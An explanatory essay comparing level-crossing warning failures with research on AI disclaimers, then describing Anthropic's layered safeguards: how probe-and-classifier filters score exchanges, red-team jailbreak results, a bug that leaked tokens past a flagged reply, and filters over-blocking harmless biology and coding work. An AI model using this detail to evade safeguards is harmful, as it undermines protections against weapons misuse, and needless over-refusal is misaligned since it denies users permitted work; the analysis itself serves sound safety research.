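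A gate blocks vehicles that approach from the front, but it has no effect on those that are already past it or that enter from the side. At South Geelong, Victoria, in 2023, a truck reached the tracks from an unsealed side road that bypassed the working lights and gates, as Napier-Sewell (2025) reports from the official investigation.

Fox River Grove had a further safeguard for vehicles that had crossed. When the railway equipment detected a train, it sent a signal to the traffic lights, which were supposed to turn green and let waiting vehicles drive clear. NTSB's *Collision of Northeast Illinois Regional Commuter Railroad Corporation (METRA) Train* (1996) explains that the timing was wrong. The traffic lights first gave pedestrians 12 seconds to finish crossing, then showed the main road yellow for 4.5 seconds and red for 1.5. Vehicles near the tracks therefore waited 18 seconds for a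 green light, while the railway guaranteed only 20 seconds between the start of the warning and the train's arrival.

The NTSB calculated that the light turned green between two and six seconds before the collision. An average driver would have needed about 2.6 seconds to notice and react to it, and the bus another 1.8 seconds to move out of the way, for a total of 4.4 seconds. An attentive driver might therefore have escaped, but only if the green came early in that range. This driver was looking in her mirror because the passengers behind her had started shouting about the train.

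The bus driver was a substitute who had never driven the route. The regular drivers knew that a bus didn't fit in the space beyond the tracks, so they waited before crossing, but nobody had written this down for her. The warning lights were probably already behind her when they began to flash, and tests showed that a driver could not hear the train's horn with the bus radio on.

The crossing had become more dangerous in stages. In 1989, despite the railway's concerns, the state widened the main road, reducing the space between it and the railway from about 80 feet to 45. Until October 1994, the traffic lights usually turned green six seconds after the railway's signal, which left at least 14 seconds to clear the tracks. New controllers then added the pedestrian phase automatically on weekday mornings, even if nobody was waiting to cross. A later survey counted four pedestrians using the crosswalk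 in 12 hours.

People noticed that something was wrong before the bus accident. The state's contractor answered 12 maintenance calls about the signals at this junction and a neighbouring one between January and September 1995. A train clipped a pickup truck in the same spot five weeks before the accident. Each time, technicians tested the traffic lights and found them working as programmed, but nobody had checked the program's timing against the arrival of a fast train.

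The NTSB attributed the bus's position on the tracks to failures by the state transport department, which had not recognised the short space or the late green light, and by the school district, which had not identified hazards on its routes. After the accident, the NTSB asked every state to inspect crossings with linked traffic lights. The states reviewed 3,360 and corrected the timing at 52, or about 1.5%. This is closer to a failure rate than any single accident investigation could provide, because it includes crossings without a collision. However, the corrections listed by state were all in Illinois, Minnesota and Arkansas. The other states, with about 3,000 of the crossings, listed none, so some of them may have used a looser standard.

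### Kecskemét: a warning that usually ran long

After the accident, Illinois had the traffic signals skip the pedestrian phase when a train was coming and had the railway raise its warning-time setting from 25 to 45 seconds. The extra time helps vehicles clear the tracks, but drivers who learn that the warning is long may stop waiting for the train.

Drivers at a half-barrier crossing in Kecskemét, Hungary, had learned that the barriers came down well before most trains arrived, and they drove around them. In 1973 an express arrived sooner after the barriers came down than the trains drivers were used to, causing a fatal collision.

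Suppose slow trains arrive 60 seconds after the warning starts and an express arrives after 20. A driver who reaches the barrier 15 seconds into the warning has 45 seconds to get round it if the train is slow, but only five if it is the express, and the barrier looks the same in both cases. Each safe trip ahead of a slow train strengthens the driver's habit of going round the barrier, which is deadly when an express is coming.

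Fox River Grove had a similar spread in warning times, even though its equipment measured each train's speed. When the NTSB timed about 15 trains there, the warnings lasted from 20 to 155 seconds. Its report also describes a 1991 University of Tennessee study of 3,500 drivers at three active crossings. Most expected a train within 20 seconds of the warning, and many began taking risks when the warning lasted more than 30 to 40 seconds. Warning times therefore need to be consistent as well as long enough, since neither a longer warning nor a half barrier helps much if drivers have learned to go round the barrier.

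### Equipment that does not detect the train

In a rarer kind of failure, the warning lights stay off when a train comes. Under US rules, an activation failure occurs when a crossing's equipment gives less than 20 seconds of warning. Railways must report every activation failure to the Federal Railroad Administration within 15 days, and any that leads to a collision by telephone within 24 hours.

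A track circuit is fail-safe against a broken rail, but it depends on the train's wheels making electrical contact with the rails. Rust or dirt can prevent that contact, and the equipment then registers an occupied track as empty. A half barrier gives no protection against this failure, because the same circuit operates it. The Federal Railroad Administration issued a safety bulletin on undetected trains in December 2025.

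Railways must report activation failures even when nobody is hurt, so the reports can reveal a fault before it kills anyone. Comparing the number of failures with the number of collisions would be misleading, because many failures happen when no car is near. To estimate the risk to drivers, researchers would have to compare the number of failures that led to collisions with the number of trains that passed active crossings.

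They would also need reliable records, since a collision where the lights stayed dark can look the same afterwards as one where the driver ignored working lights. At Kerang, the trackside monitor settled the question. At Fox River Grove, the recorder was broken, and the NTSB had to run test trains to estimate how much warning the bus driver had received. The NTSB recommended that the government require recorders on all new and improved installations at crossings linked to traffic lights, and proper maintenance of the recorders already in place there.

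## Experiments on warnings shown to software and AI users

Software users and drivers at a quiet crossing have much the same reason to ignore a warning, since nearly every time nothing bad happens. But software warnings are easier to study, because a researcher can show a warning to a random half of the participants and compare the two halves directly. States choose which crossings get lights, which biases before-and-after comparisons.

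### Browser warnings that interrupt

The early evidence comes from web browsers, which warn people about phishing sites (fake pages that steal passwords). Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, invited 60 people to a laboratory for what they called an online shopping study. Participants bought paper clips on Amazon and a cheap gadget on eBay with their own credit cards, then checked their email, where they found fake messages from the two shops. Nearly everyone clicked a link in one. What they saw next depended on their browser:

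| Warning | People | Recognised the warning | Entered details on a fake site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, interrupting | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, interrupting | 20 | 10 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, not interrupting | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| None | 10 | – | 9 |

One kind of warning interrupted the user, who had to choose between leaving the site and continuing. The other was a small box that offered no choice and disappeared if the user was typing when it came up. Egelman and colleagues called the first kind "active" and the second "passive", but by the definitions used for level crossings both were active, because a suspicious site triggered them. The small box worked no better than no warning, so responding to danger was not enough on its own to make a warning effective.

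Participants kept the browser they already used, so they were not randomly assigned to groups. Comparing only the two Internet Explorer warnings avoids differences between browsers. In that comparison, 45% of participants shown the interrupting warning fell victim, compared with 90% of those shown the other warning. The interruption may not explain the whole difference, because the larger, interrupting warning also recommended leaving the site.

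In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how people responded to more than 25 million Firefox and Chrome warnings on their own computers. According to the security news site Threatpost, they collected the data over two months in the spring of 2013. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. When the browser could not confirm a site's identity, they continued past a third of the warnings in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

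All of these warnings interrupted the user, so their design must matter too, unless Chrome's users were less cautious. Google later redesigned Chrome's identity warning to make the safe choice more prominent, and the share of users who turned back rose from 37% to 62%. Continuing is sometimes safe, because a harmless site with a badly configured certificate can trigger the same warning.

Browser makers replaced the warnings in these studies long ago, so the percentages are out of date. They still show that most people will heed some warnings, even in daily use.

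### Why familiar warnings lose their effect

Habituation means paying less attention to something after seeing it many times. Egelman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with Microsoft Windows message boxes, in which participants who had seen a warning several times dismissed it without reading it. They did the same when a similar warning appeared in another situation, and only a more urgent-looking warning got their attention back.

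The same thing probably happened with the interrupting warning in Internet Explorer. The browser used a similar screen for expired security certificates, which people often saw on sites they trusted. Half of the Internet Explorer group recognised the warning, compared with a fifth of the Firefox group. Across the study, people who recognised a warning were less likely to read it and more likely to ignore it, and one explained, "Oh, I always ignore those".

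Two others closed the window without reading anything and clicked the link again, repeating this four or five times because they thought the shop's website was broken. The warning still protected them because closing it did not open the fake site, which resembles the fail-safe design of a track circuit.

According to CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue*, Akhawe and Felt recommended that designers limit the number of alerts people see. A chatbot that shows the same warning under every conversation goes against this advice.

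### Disclaimers on AI answers

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three cases, each of which fitted two diagnoses. After choosing one diagnosis, students read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, in favour of the other. Half of the students also saw a prominent notice that read, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

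Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the notice and 15.3% without it. The trial found no clear effect, but the confidence interval is wide enough that the notice could have roughly halved or doubled the changes. The students also gave the AI about half as much weight as people usually give an adviser in such experiments, so there was little reliance for a warning to reduce. Both diagnoses were plausible, so the trial could not distinguish bad advice from good.

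For *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Bo, Wan and Anderson recruited 400 people online. Each person answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. After each answer, participants saw advice from GPT-4o and could revise their answer. The researchers arranged for about half of the logic advice to be wrong, and paid a small bonus for correct answers.

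One group saw plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a disclaimer asking them to verify it. A third saw the words the model was least sure of highlighted in red or pink. The fourth got the reasoning without the final answer, and had to work that out. The table shows how often people who had disagreed with the advice then followed it:

| Advice | Logic: followed when right | Logic: followed when wrong | Beans: moved towards good advice | Beans: moved towards bad advice |
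|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 91% | 85% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 91% | 78% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 93% | 77% |
| Final answer withheld | 58% | 37% | 67% | 57% |

On the logic questions, the disclaimer cut reliance on wrong advice by 12 percentage points without reducing reliance on right advice. This was the experiment's best result for a static warning, but the evidence for it is weak. Bo and colleagues judged each method by the ratio of good to bad reliance. They compared this ratio with the plain-advice group's 12 times, across the three methods and both tasks, and only the disclaimer on the logic questions improved it significantly (p = 0.04). One such result in 12 could easily happen by chance. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups in either task.

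Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, report a much clearer benefit. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed a political topic with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read a paragraph explaining that a chatbot can have motives other than accuracy and that people can prompt one to persuade or manipulate.

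The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). The absolute effect was small, about 2 points on a 100-point scale. People who saw no warning moved by 8.4 points on average, so a 2-point reduction is about a quarter, well below 48%. These averages weight the topics differently, so neither figure is exact.

This warning was longer than the one for medical students, gave a reason for suspicion, and appeared just before a conversation in which the chatbot had been instructed to persuade participants. Any of these differences could explain why it worked and the other did not. Most chatbots in ordinary use are not instructed to persuade people, so the same warning would usually be a false alarm. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether it makes people resist persuasion that would benefit them, such as a chatbot correcting a false belief.

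Training in AI doesn't fully protect users either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive ChatGPT suggestions with or without deliberate errors, and the doctors who received the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because all the doctors had been trained, the trial can't show how much the training helped.

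### Trust and behaviour

In many studies of disclaimers, people report how much they trust an answer, but trust and behaviour don't always change together. Orchinik and Rand's warning reduced persuasion without significantly reducing trust in AI. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of experiments on AI errors, describes the opposite result in a 2025 study by Spearing and colleagues. A warning about AI as a source lowered general trust in it, but AI-generated misinformation influenced people's reasoning as much as before.

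People are also poor judges of what influenced them. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people to rate how much a disclaimer had affected their opinion of a short text. Without a disclaimer, they still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost the same as with one. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people whether they would seek a second opinion after reading medical advice from a chatbot, and found that disclaimers had mixed effects. Participants were stating intentions about imaginary symptoms, so their answers are weak evidence for or against disclaimers.

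### Uncertainty about a particular answer

A general disclaimer does not show which answer is wrong. A warning beside the doubtful claim would be more useful, just as lights flash at the crossing a train is approaching.

The highlighting in Bo and colleagues' experiment attempted this. On the logic questions, it cut reliance on wrong advice by 18 percentage points, more than the disclaimer did, but it also cut reliance on right advice by 14. The second fall was not statistically significant, but if it is real, it could outweigh the first. Suppose a user disagrees with an AI 100 times and the AI is right in 90 of those cases. Highlighting would stop the user from accepting about 2 wrong answers and about 13 right ones. Even if the AI were right in only half of the cases, the gain and the loss would be nearly equal.

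Villavicencio, Pan and Wang obtained worse results with medical questions in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026). They randomly assigned 192 people to see no uncertainty information, one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words. Each person answered eight hard questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which was wrong on four of them. Participants could search the web or open the links provided.

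Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, perhaps because the unshaded words looked safe by comparison. Scores for each step made people less likely to check the answer elsewhere; they may have treated the scores as a check. Both kinds of score lowered people's confidence in their own answers, and none of the three displays reliably improved accuracy.

The problem may be the signal itself, which can be less reliable than a track circuit must be for a level crossing to stay in service. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used ordinary methods of estimating uncertainty, which often give high confidence to wrong answers. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models reported an average confidence of 94% in their explanations, regardless of their quality.

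Better signals do seem to help. Blanchard and colleagues report a 2025 finding by Steyvers and others that people could tell right answers from wrong ones more easily when the model's wording matched its internal confidence. In a 2024 experiment that Villavicencio and colleagues summarise, the first-person phrase "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty.

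Links to sources may help more than either kind of warning, because they make an answer easier to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) varied whether an AI's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it had clickable sources. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced it on wrong ones.

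### Making users stop and think

Designers can also slow people down, as the interrupting browser warnings did. Bo and colleagues did this by withholding the final answer, which produced the largest falls in reliance on wrong advice, from 56% to 37% on the logic questions and from 85% to 57% on the beans. But with the beans, reliance on good advice fell almost as far, from 91% to 67%. Participants had to finish the calculation themselves, and many apparently decided the advice wasn't worth the effort. Relative to the time they spent on their first answer, they spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who got it in full.

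A question can make people pause without hiding anything from them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts that made people examine an AI's plan for a writing task. People who got prompts about the plan's assumptions missed significantly fewer of its errors than people who got "what if" prompts. Neither group differed significantly from people who got no prompt, so the experiment shows that the choice of question can matter, but not that asking one helps. The prompts did not significantly change how often people doubted correct plans.

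These results also suggest that the control groups were more careful than ordinary users. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment had to answer before seeing the advice, which itself prompts people to think. Someone who asks a chatbot before forming a view may rely on its answer more. There might then be more reliance for a warning to reduce, or the person might be less likely to read the warning.

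### The decline of medical disclaimers

Disclaimers became rarer in AI models' answers while researchers were testing them. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released from 2022 to 2025. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it made clear that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models.

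Only one model represents 2022, so part of the decline could come from the changing mix of companies. But the share also fell within each of these companies:

| Company | Earlier model | Share with disclaimer | 2025 model | Share with disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2022) | 26.3% | GPT-4.5 | 0% |
| xAI | Grok Beta (2023) | 6% | Grok 3 | 0% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024) | 57.2% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.1% |
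| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 7.3% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.8% |

Across all years, disclaimers were rarest in answers about drug safety and interactions (2.5%), where a mistake can be dangerous.

Sharma and colleagues also report that the rate of disclaimers in answers to questions about medical images fell from 19.6% to 1.05%. The second figure doesn't fit their results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which attached disclaimers to 69% of chest X-rays and about a quarter of mammograms and skin photographs. A simple average of the four 2025 models would be about 10%, which is a smaller decline.

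Sharma and colleagues tested the models through the companies' programming interfaces, so they did not count the fixed disclaimer under the chat box in consumer apps. They also did not count advice to see a doctor, which makes a large difference. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) put 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers recommended consulting a professional. Grok 3, which never gave a disclaimer in Sharma and colleagues' test, clearly recommended a doctor or urgent care in 89% of its answers.

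The questions differed because Reis and colleagues kept only those about undiagnosed symptoms. Even so, the models' answers apparently still included cautionary advice, but mostly no longer described the models' own limits. Advice such as "see a doctor today" may help a patient more than a disclaimer such as "I am not a doctor".

Disclaimers may also have returned in newer models for some questions. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, an August 2026 evaluation of answers about low back pain, found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to text questions, including all those from ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. It found them in only 28% of answers to questions with images, though that figure is rough because there were just five such questions.

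It is not clear why the disclaimers declined. O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* reports that Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher not involved in the 2025 study, suggested that companies might be trying to win users' trust. Sharma and colleagues found that models that diagnosed more accurately gave fewer disclaimers on images, so the companies may also have thought disclaimers less necessary.

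### Static and triggered warnings

Blanchard and colleagues conclude from their review that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects, and that warnings about where an AI tends to fail look more promising. They cite a 2023 study by Cabrera and others in which descriptions of an AI's typical mistakes helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. But the evidence for targeted warnings is more limited, and some of it conflicts with this conclusion. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, telling people which position the chatbot would argue for worked no better than the general warning.

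None of these AI experiments directly compared a triggered warning with a static one. The closest evidence is from the browser experiments, where a triggered warning helped if it interrupted people but was useless if they could overlook it.

A triggered warning also needs a reliable trigger. Reis and colleagues found that models recommended a doctor more urgently when the patient's symptoms were more serious, so the models responded to danger in the question, but harmful advice in the answer is harder to detect. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten invented cases and found that DeepSeek R1's disclaimers were almost unrelated to how often its advice was potentially harmful.

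Even a good detector would raise many false alarms if errors were rare. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and the detector flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Users would see 40 true warnings and 95 false ones, so about 30% of the warnings would be true. Simulator drivers who faced mostly false crossing signals violated them more often when no train was coming, and AI users might learn to dismiss detector warnings in the same way. A static disclaimer would appear on all 1,000 answers and be right about 5% of them.

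### Daily use, and users who want the harmful result

These experiments were short, so the warnings were still fresh to participants. Half of the participants in Bo and colleagues' experiment finished within ten minutes, after seeing four pieces of advice, and the medical students saw only three. Orchinik and Rand measured people's views straight after a single conversation. Bo and colleagues caution that a static disclaimer may lose its effect over time, and someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year has seen its disclaimer thousands of times.

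Short tasks could also make warnings look less useful than they are. A person risking a few cents has little reason to spend ten minutes checking an answer, but might do so before taking a new medicine. Bo and colleagues asked participants not to consult other sources, so people who took the disclaimer seriously could not follow its advice. Records from live services avoid these problems but rarely include a randomly assigned control group.

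The people in all of these experiments also want to avoid the harm. The shoppers didn't want to give away their passwords, and the students wanted the right diagnosis. Even drivers who go round a lowered gate want to get across before the train. A warning can help such people notice something they had missed. But a swindler who asks a chatbot for a fake letter from a bank already knows it will deceive someone and wants it for that purpose.

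## Tests of automated refusals and filters in AI systems

To stop the swindler, the product itself has to withhold the fake bank letter. Developers use several layers of safeguards because each layer misses some dangerous requests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published detailed results for most of these layers. It ran most of the tests itself, on its own products.

### One request's path through the layers

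Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent. The developer may have put the earliest safeguard in place months before, by leaving weapons chemistry out of the model's training data. A model that never learned the steps can't explain them, however the user words the request.

A model that can answer a dangerous question may still refuse because of its training. Some users get past this training with unusual prompts, known as jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak works on most of the dangerous questions in a field, so it is far more useful to an attacker than one that works on a single question.

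A classifier adds a check that works even if the model would have answered. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe one that Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5. While the model writes its reply, a small calculation known as a probe scores the exchange for danger. The probe uses numbers the model has already computed, so it costs almost nothing to run. If its score passes a threshold, a larger classifier scores the prompt and reply together, and the software combines the two results:

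final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the software blocks anything above 0. The nerve agent request might get 3 from the probe and 4 from the classifier, for a final score of 3.45, and the reply stops. A student who asks why nerve agents are poisonous might get 1 from the probe and −3 from the classifier. The final score is −0.8, so the student gets an answer. (The weights are real, but the threshold and scores are invented.)

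The classifier has to evaluate the prompt and the reply together because either can look harmless by itself. Anthropic's earlier filters scored them separately, and attackers exploited this.

A product can pass a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, did this with most requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and told the user each time. Anthropic also keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to look for misuse spread over many requests.

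### The newest filters

In November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strong filters for hacking and biology. Mythos has fewer filters, and vetted organisations can apply to use it. Testers can therefore compare the same model under stronger and weaker filters at the same time.

One such comparison covers the previous version, from September. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software blog post, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a coding test. The hacking filters had activated on tasks that involved no hacking.

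Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which covers pre-release tests of the two models, reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. But paddo points out that every successful attack in the company's tests ran on the weaker model that answers flagged requests. Passing a request to that model limits the help an attacker gets but doesn't guarantee a refusal.

Before the original Fable 5 was released in June, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. Another outside partner sent it single requests for help with cyberattacks, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. However, the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test.

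Three days after the release, the US government restricted the model because Amazon researchers had found a way past its filters. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a retrained classifier now blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. This is a good result against a known attack, but it doesn't show how well the classifier will block new ones, because Anthropic trained it on the same behaviour it was tested on.

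### Constitutional Classifiers

The hacking and biology filters extend a method that Anthropic introduced in 2025. It starts with a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content. For example, the list might allow explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then writes many example requests and replies for each rule, and the developers train the filter on them. To cover a new danger, they change the list and train the filter again.

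Cunningham and colleagues paid people to try to jailbreak four versions. The testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew out answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the harmful detail that an unfiltered model would give.

| Version, newest first | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Real traffic refused |
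|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |

The fall in cost is large and clear, but the improvement in security is less certain. At the oldest version's rate of 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, the newest would have had about 3.7 in 198,000. If the two versions were equally secure, one or none would still occur by chance about 12% of the time. The versions also protected different models, and the questions and payments changed during the programme. Expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the version that combines a small classifier with a larger one, using automated tools and much effort.

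The best-known figures come from the method's first paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Sharma, Tong and colleagues assembled thousands of jailbreak attempts aimed at ten chemical-weapons questions. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time against a version of Claude with only trained refusal and under 5% of the time with the classifiers. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the second figure as 4.4%, which means the classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The classifiers required 23.7% more computation and raised the share of ordinary conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points.

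Sharma, Tong and colleagues had removed prompts that failed even on a model without refusal training. The 86% is therefore the success rate of unusually good attacks, not of all attempts to misuse a chatbot.

They also paid people to attack an earlier prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours on it, for rewards of up to $15,000, and none got usable answers to all ten target questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product. The version with few false alarms was tested only against attacks prepared in advance. The 2026 tests are more convincing in this respect, because people attacked versions that refused less than 0.1% of ordinary requests.

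More attacks also found more weaknesses. Anthropic later reported that a bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak in the first generation of classifiers. In Cunningham and colleagues' longer test of that generation, four jailbreaks got the model to answer every target question with at least half as much detail as an unfiltered model.

A sample of the prompts that people had used against the prototype shows how much each layer contributed:

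| Safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Trained refusal | about 14% |
| Trained refusal and a prompt classifier | 2% |
| Trained refusal and classifiers on prompts and replies | 0.5% |

Trained refusal stopped few of these attacks, probably because the attackers had reworded their questions to sound harmless. The classifiers still caught most of them. Trained refusal may stop far more of the plain requests that untrained users send.

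Even an accurate classifier depends on the software around it. During the prototype's test, an error let up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) reach the user after the classifier had flagged a reply. Because of this error, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. The fault resembled the one at Fox River Grove, where the train detector worked but the traffic lights responded too late.

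### Harmless requests that filters stop

The 0.38-percentage-point rise in refusals amounts to about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. Anthropic noted at the time that the rise was not statistically significant. It has since described the newest version's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues ran the old and new designs on real traffic, the rates were 0.073% and 0.050%, a drop of about a third.

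The subjects a filter covers also make a large difference. The 0.38-point rise came from a filter that covered only chemical weapons. A similar filter that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

Refusals affect some users more than others, which these averages don't show. Fable 5's filters acted in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the weaker model replaced Fable 5 on about 8% of the tasks set by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Almost none of the biology and cybersecurity questions from another tester, Vals AI, reached Fable 5. The filters might therefore have interrupted a biology teacher's work all day without ever affecting someone drafting contracts.

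Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, as a "safety margin" to avoid missing dangerous ones. Initially, they blocked almost everything about biology. Anthropic argued that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. In August it retrained the biology classifier on more detailed rules and reduced these interventions by about 85%, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company checked that the new classifier still generally caught dangerous requests but didn't report how many it missed, so we can't tell how much of the reduction came from better accuracy and how much from leniency.

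False alarms also drive customers away. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, says users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. Some users of Fable 5.1 could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than before.

Hiding a filter can reduce false alarms. In a June statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), Anthropic explained why it had hidden some safeguards on Fable 5 from users. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and stop fewer harmless requests. The company apologised and made the safeguards visible. Users who don't know about a hidden safeguard may mistake a weakened answer for the best the model can produce.

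Most false blocks on these models seem to come from classifiers, not from trained refusal. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal by the models themselves when it tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. It reported that Claude Opus 5, tested in July, had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. In September, Mythos 5.1 also rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave bad answers to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

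### When dangerous requests are rare

Dangerous requests are probably much rarer than wrong answers, so an even larger share of a filter's alarms can be false. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter blocks 99% of the dangerous conversations and 0.5% of the harmless ones. In a million conversations, it blocks 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 99 of its roughly 5,100 blocks, or about 2%, are correct.

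In general,

share of blocks that are correct = p × c ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of conversations that are dangerous, c is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless conversations that it blocks.

A second check can greatly reduce the number of harmless conversations blocked. Suppose the filter sends the 5,100 conversations to a better classifier instead of blocking them. If this classifier confirms 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones, it blocks 94 dangerous and 50 harmless conversations. About 65% of the blocks are then correct, but the system misses six dangerous conversations instead of one.

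| Dangerous conversations | Correct blocks with one check | Correct blocks with two checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 67% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 65% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 16% |

The benefit depends on the two checks making different mistakes. A chemistry teacher's question that misleads one classifier may well mislead another trained on the same examples. If the better classifier wrongly confirmed 20% of the harmless conversations instead of 1%, there would be 1,000 false blocks, and only 9% of all blocks would be correct. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less with their larger classifier's scores than two ordinary classifiers' scores agreed with each other, which may explain why the probe and larger classifier worked well together.

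In their newest system, a second check cleared almost all of the exchanges passed to it. During a month of real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, but the system flagged only 0.05% for refusal. Out of 100,000 exchanges, that is about 5,500 second checks and 50 refusals. Nobody knows how many of those 50 exchanges were dangerous. If 1 in 10,000 exchanges is dangerous, at most 10 of the 50 were, so at least 80% of the refusals were false.

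The acceptable share of false alarms depends on what happens to flagged users. If they merely get an answer from a slightly weaker model, fifty false alarms for each real danger may be justified to prevent a weapons attack. Closing their accounts on the same evidence would be unfair. Frequent false alarms may also push people towards products without filters, much as drivers in Nebraska rushed the gates more often when no train came.

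### Long conversations and users in distress

A request for a weapon is dangerous in itself, but signs of distress can build up over hundreds of messages. Someone might mention sleeping badly one week, losing a job the next and giving away a pet the week after, without sending a message that a filter would flag.

Scoring each message separately also produces many false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one message in 63% of harmless 200-message conversations. A monitor therefore has to combine evidence from the whole conversation, and someone has to decide how much evidence is enough to act on.

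Anthropic's recent tests mostly show how well models reply to such users. In June, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 did worse than earlier models in some discussions of suicide and self-harm. The company largely fixed this by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that its own app sends with every conversation. A business that builds an app on the model doesn't automatically get those instructions. In July, similar instructions improved Opus 5's handling of harmful requests in general, in both single messages and longer exchanges.

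These results do not show what share of distressed users a system would recognise. A model might reply well to someone who says plainly that they are suicidal and still miss a user who only hints at it over several weeks.

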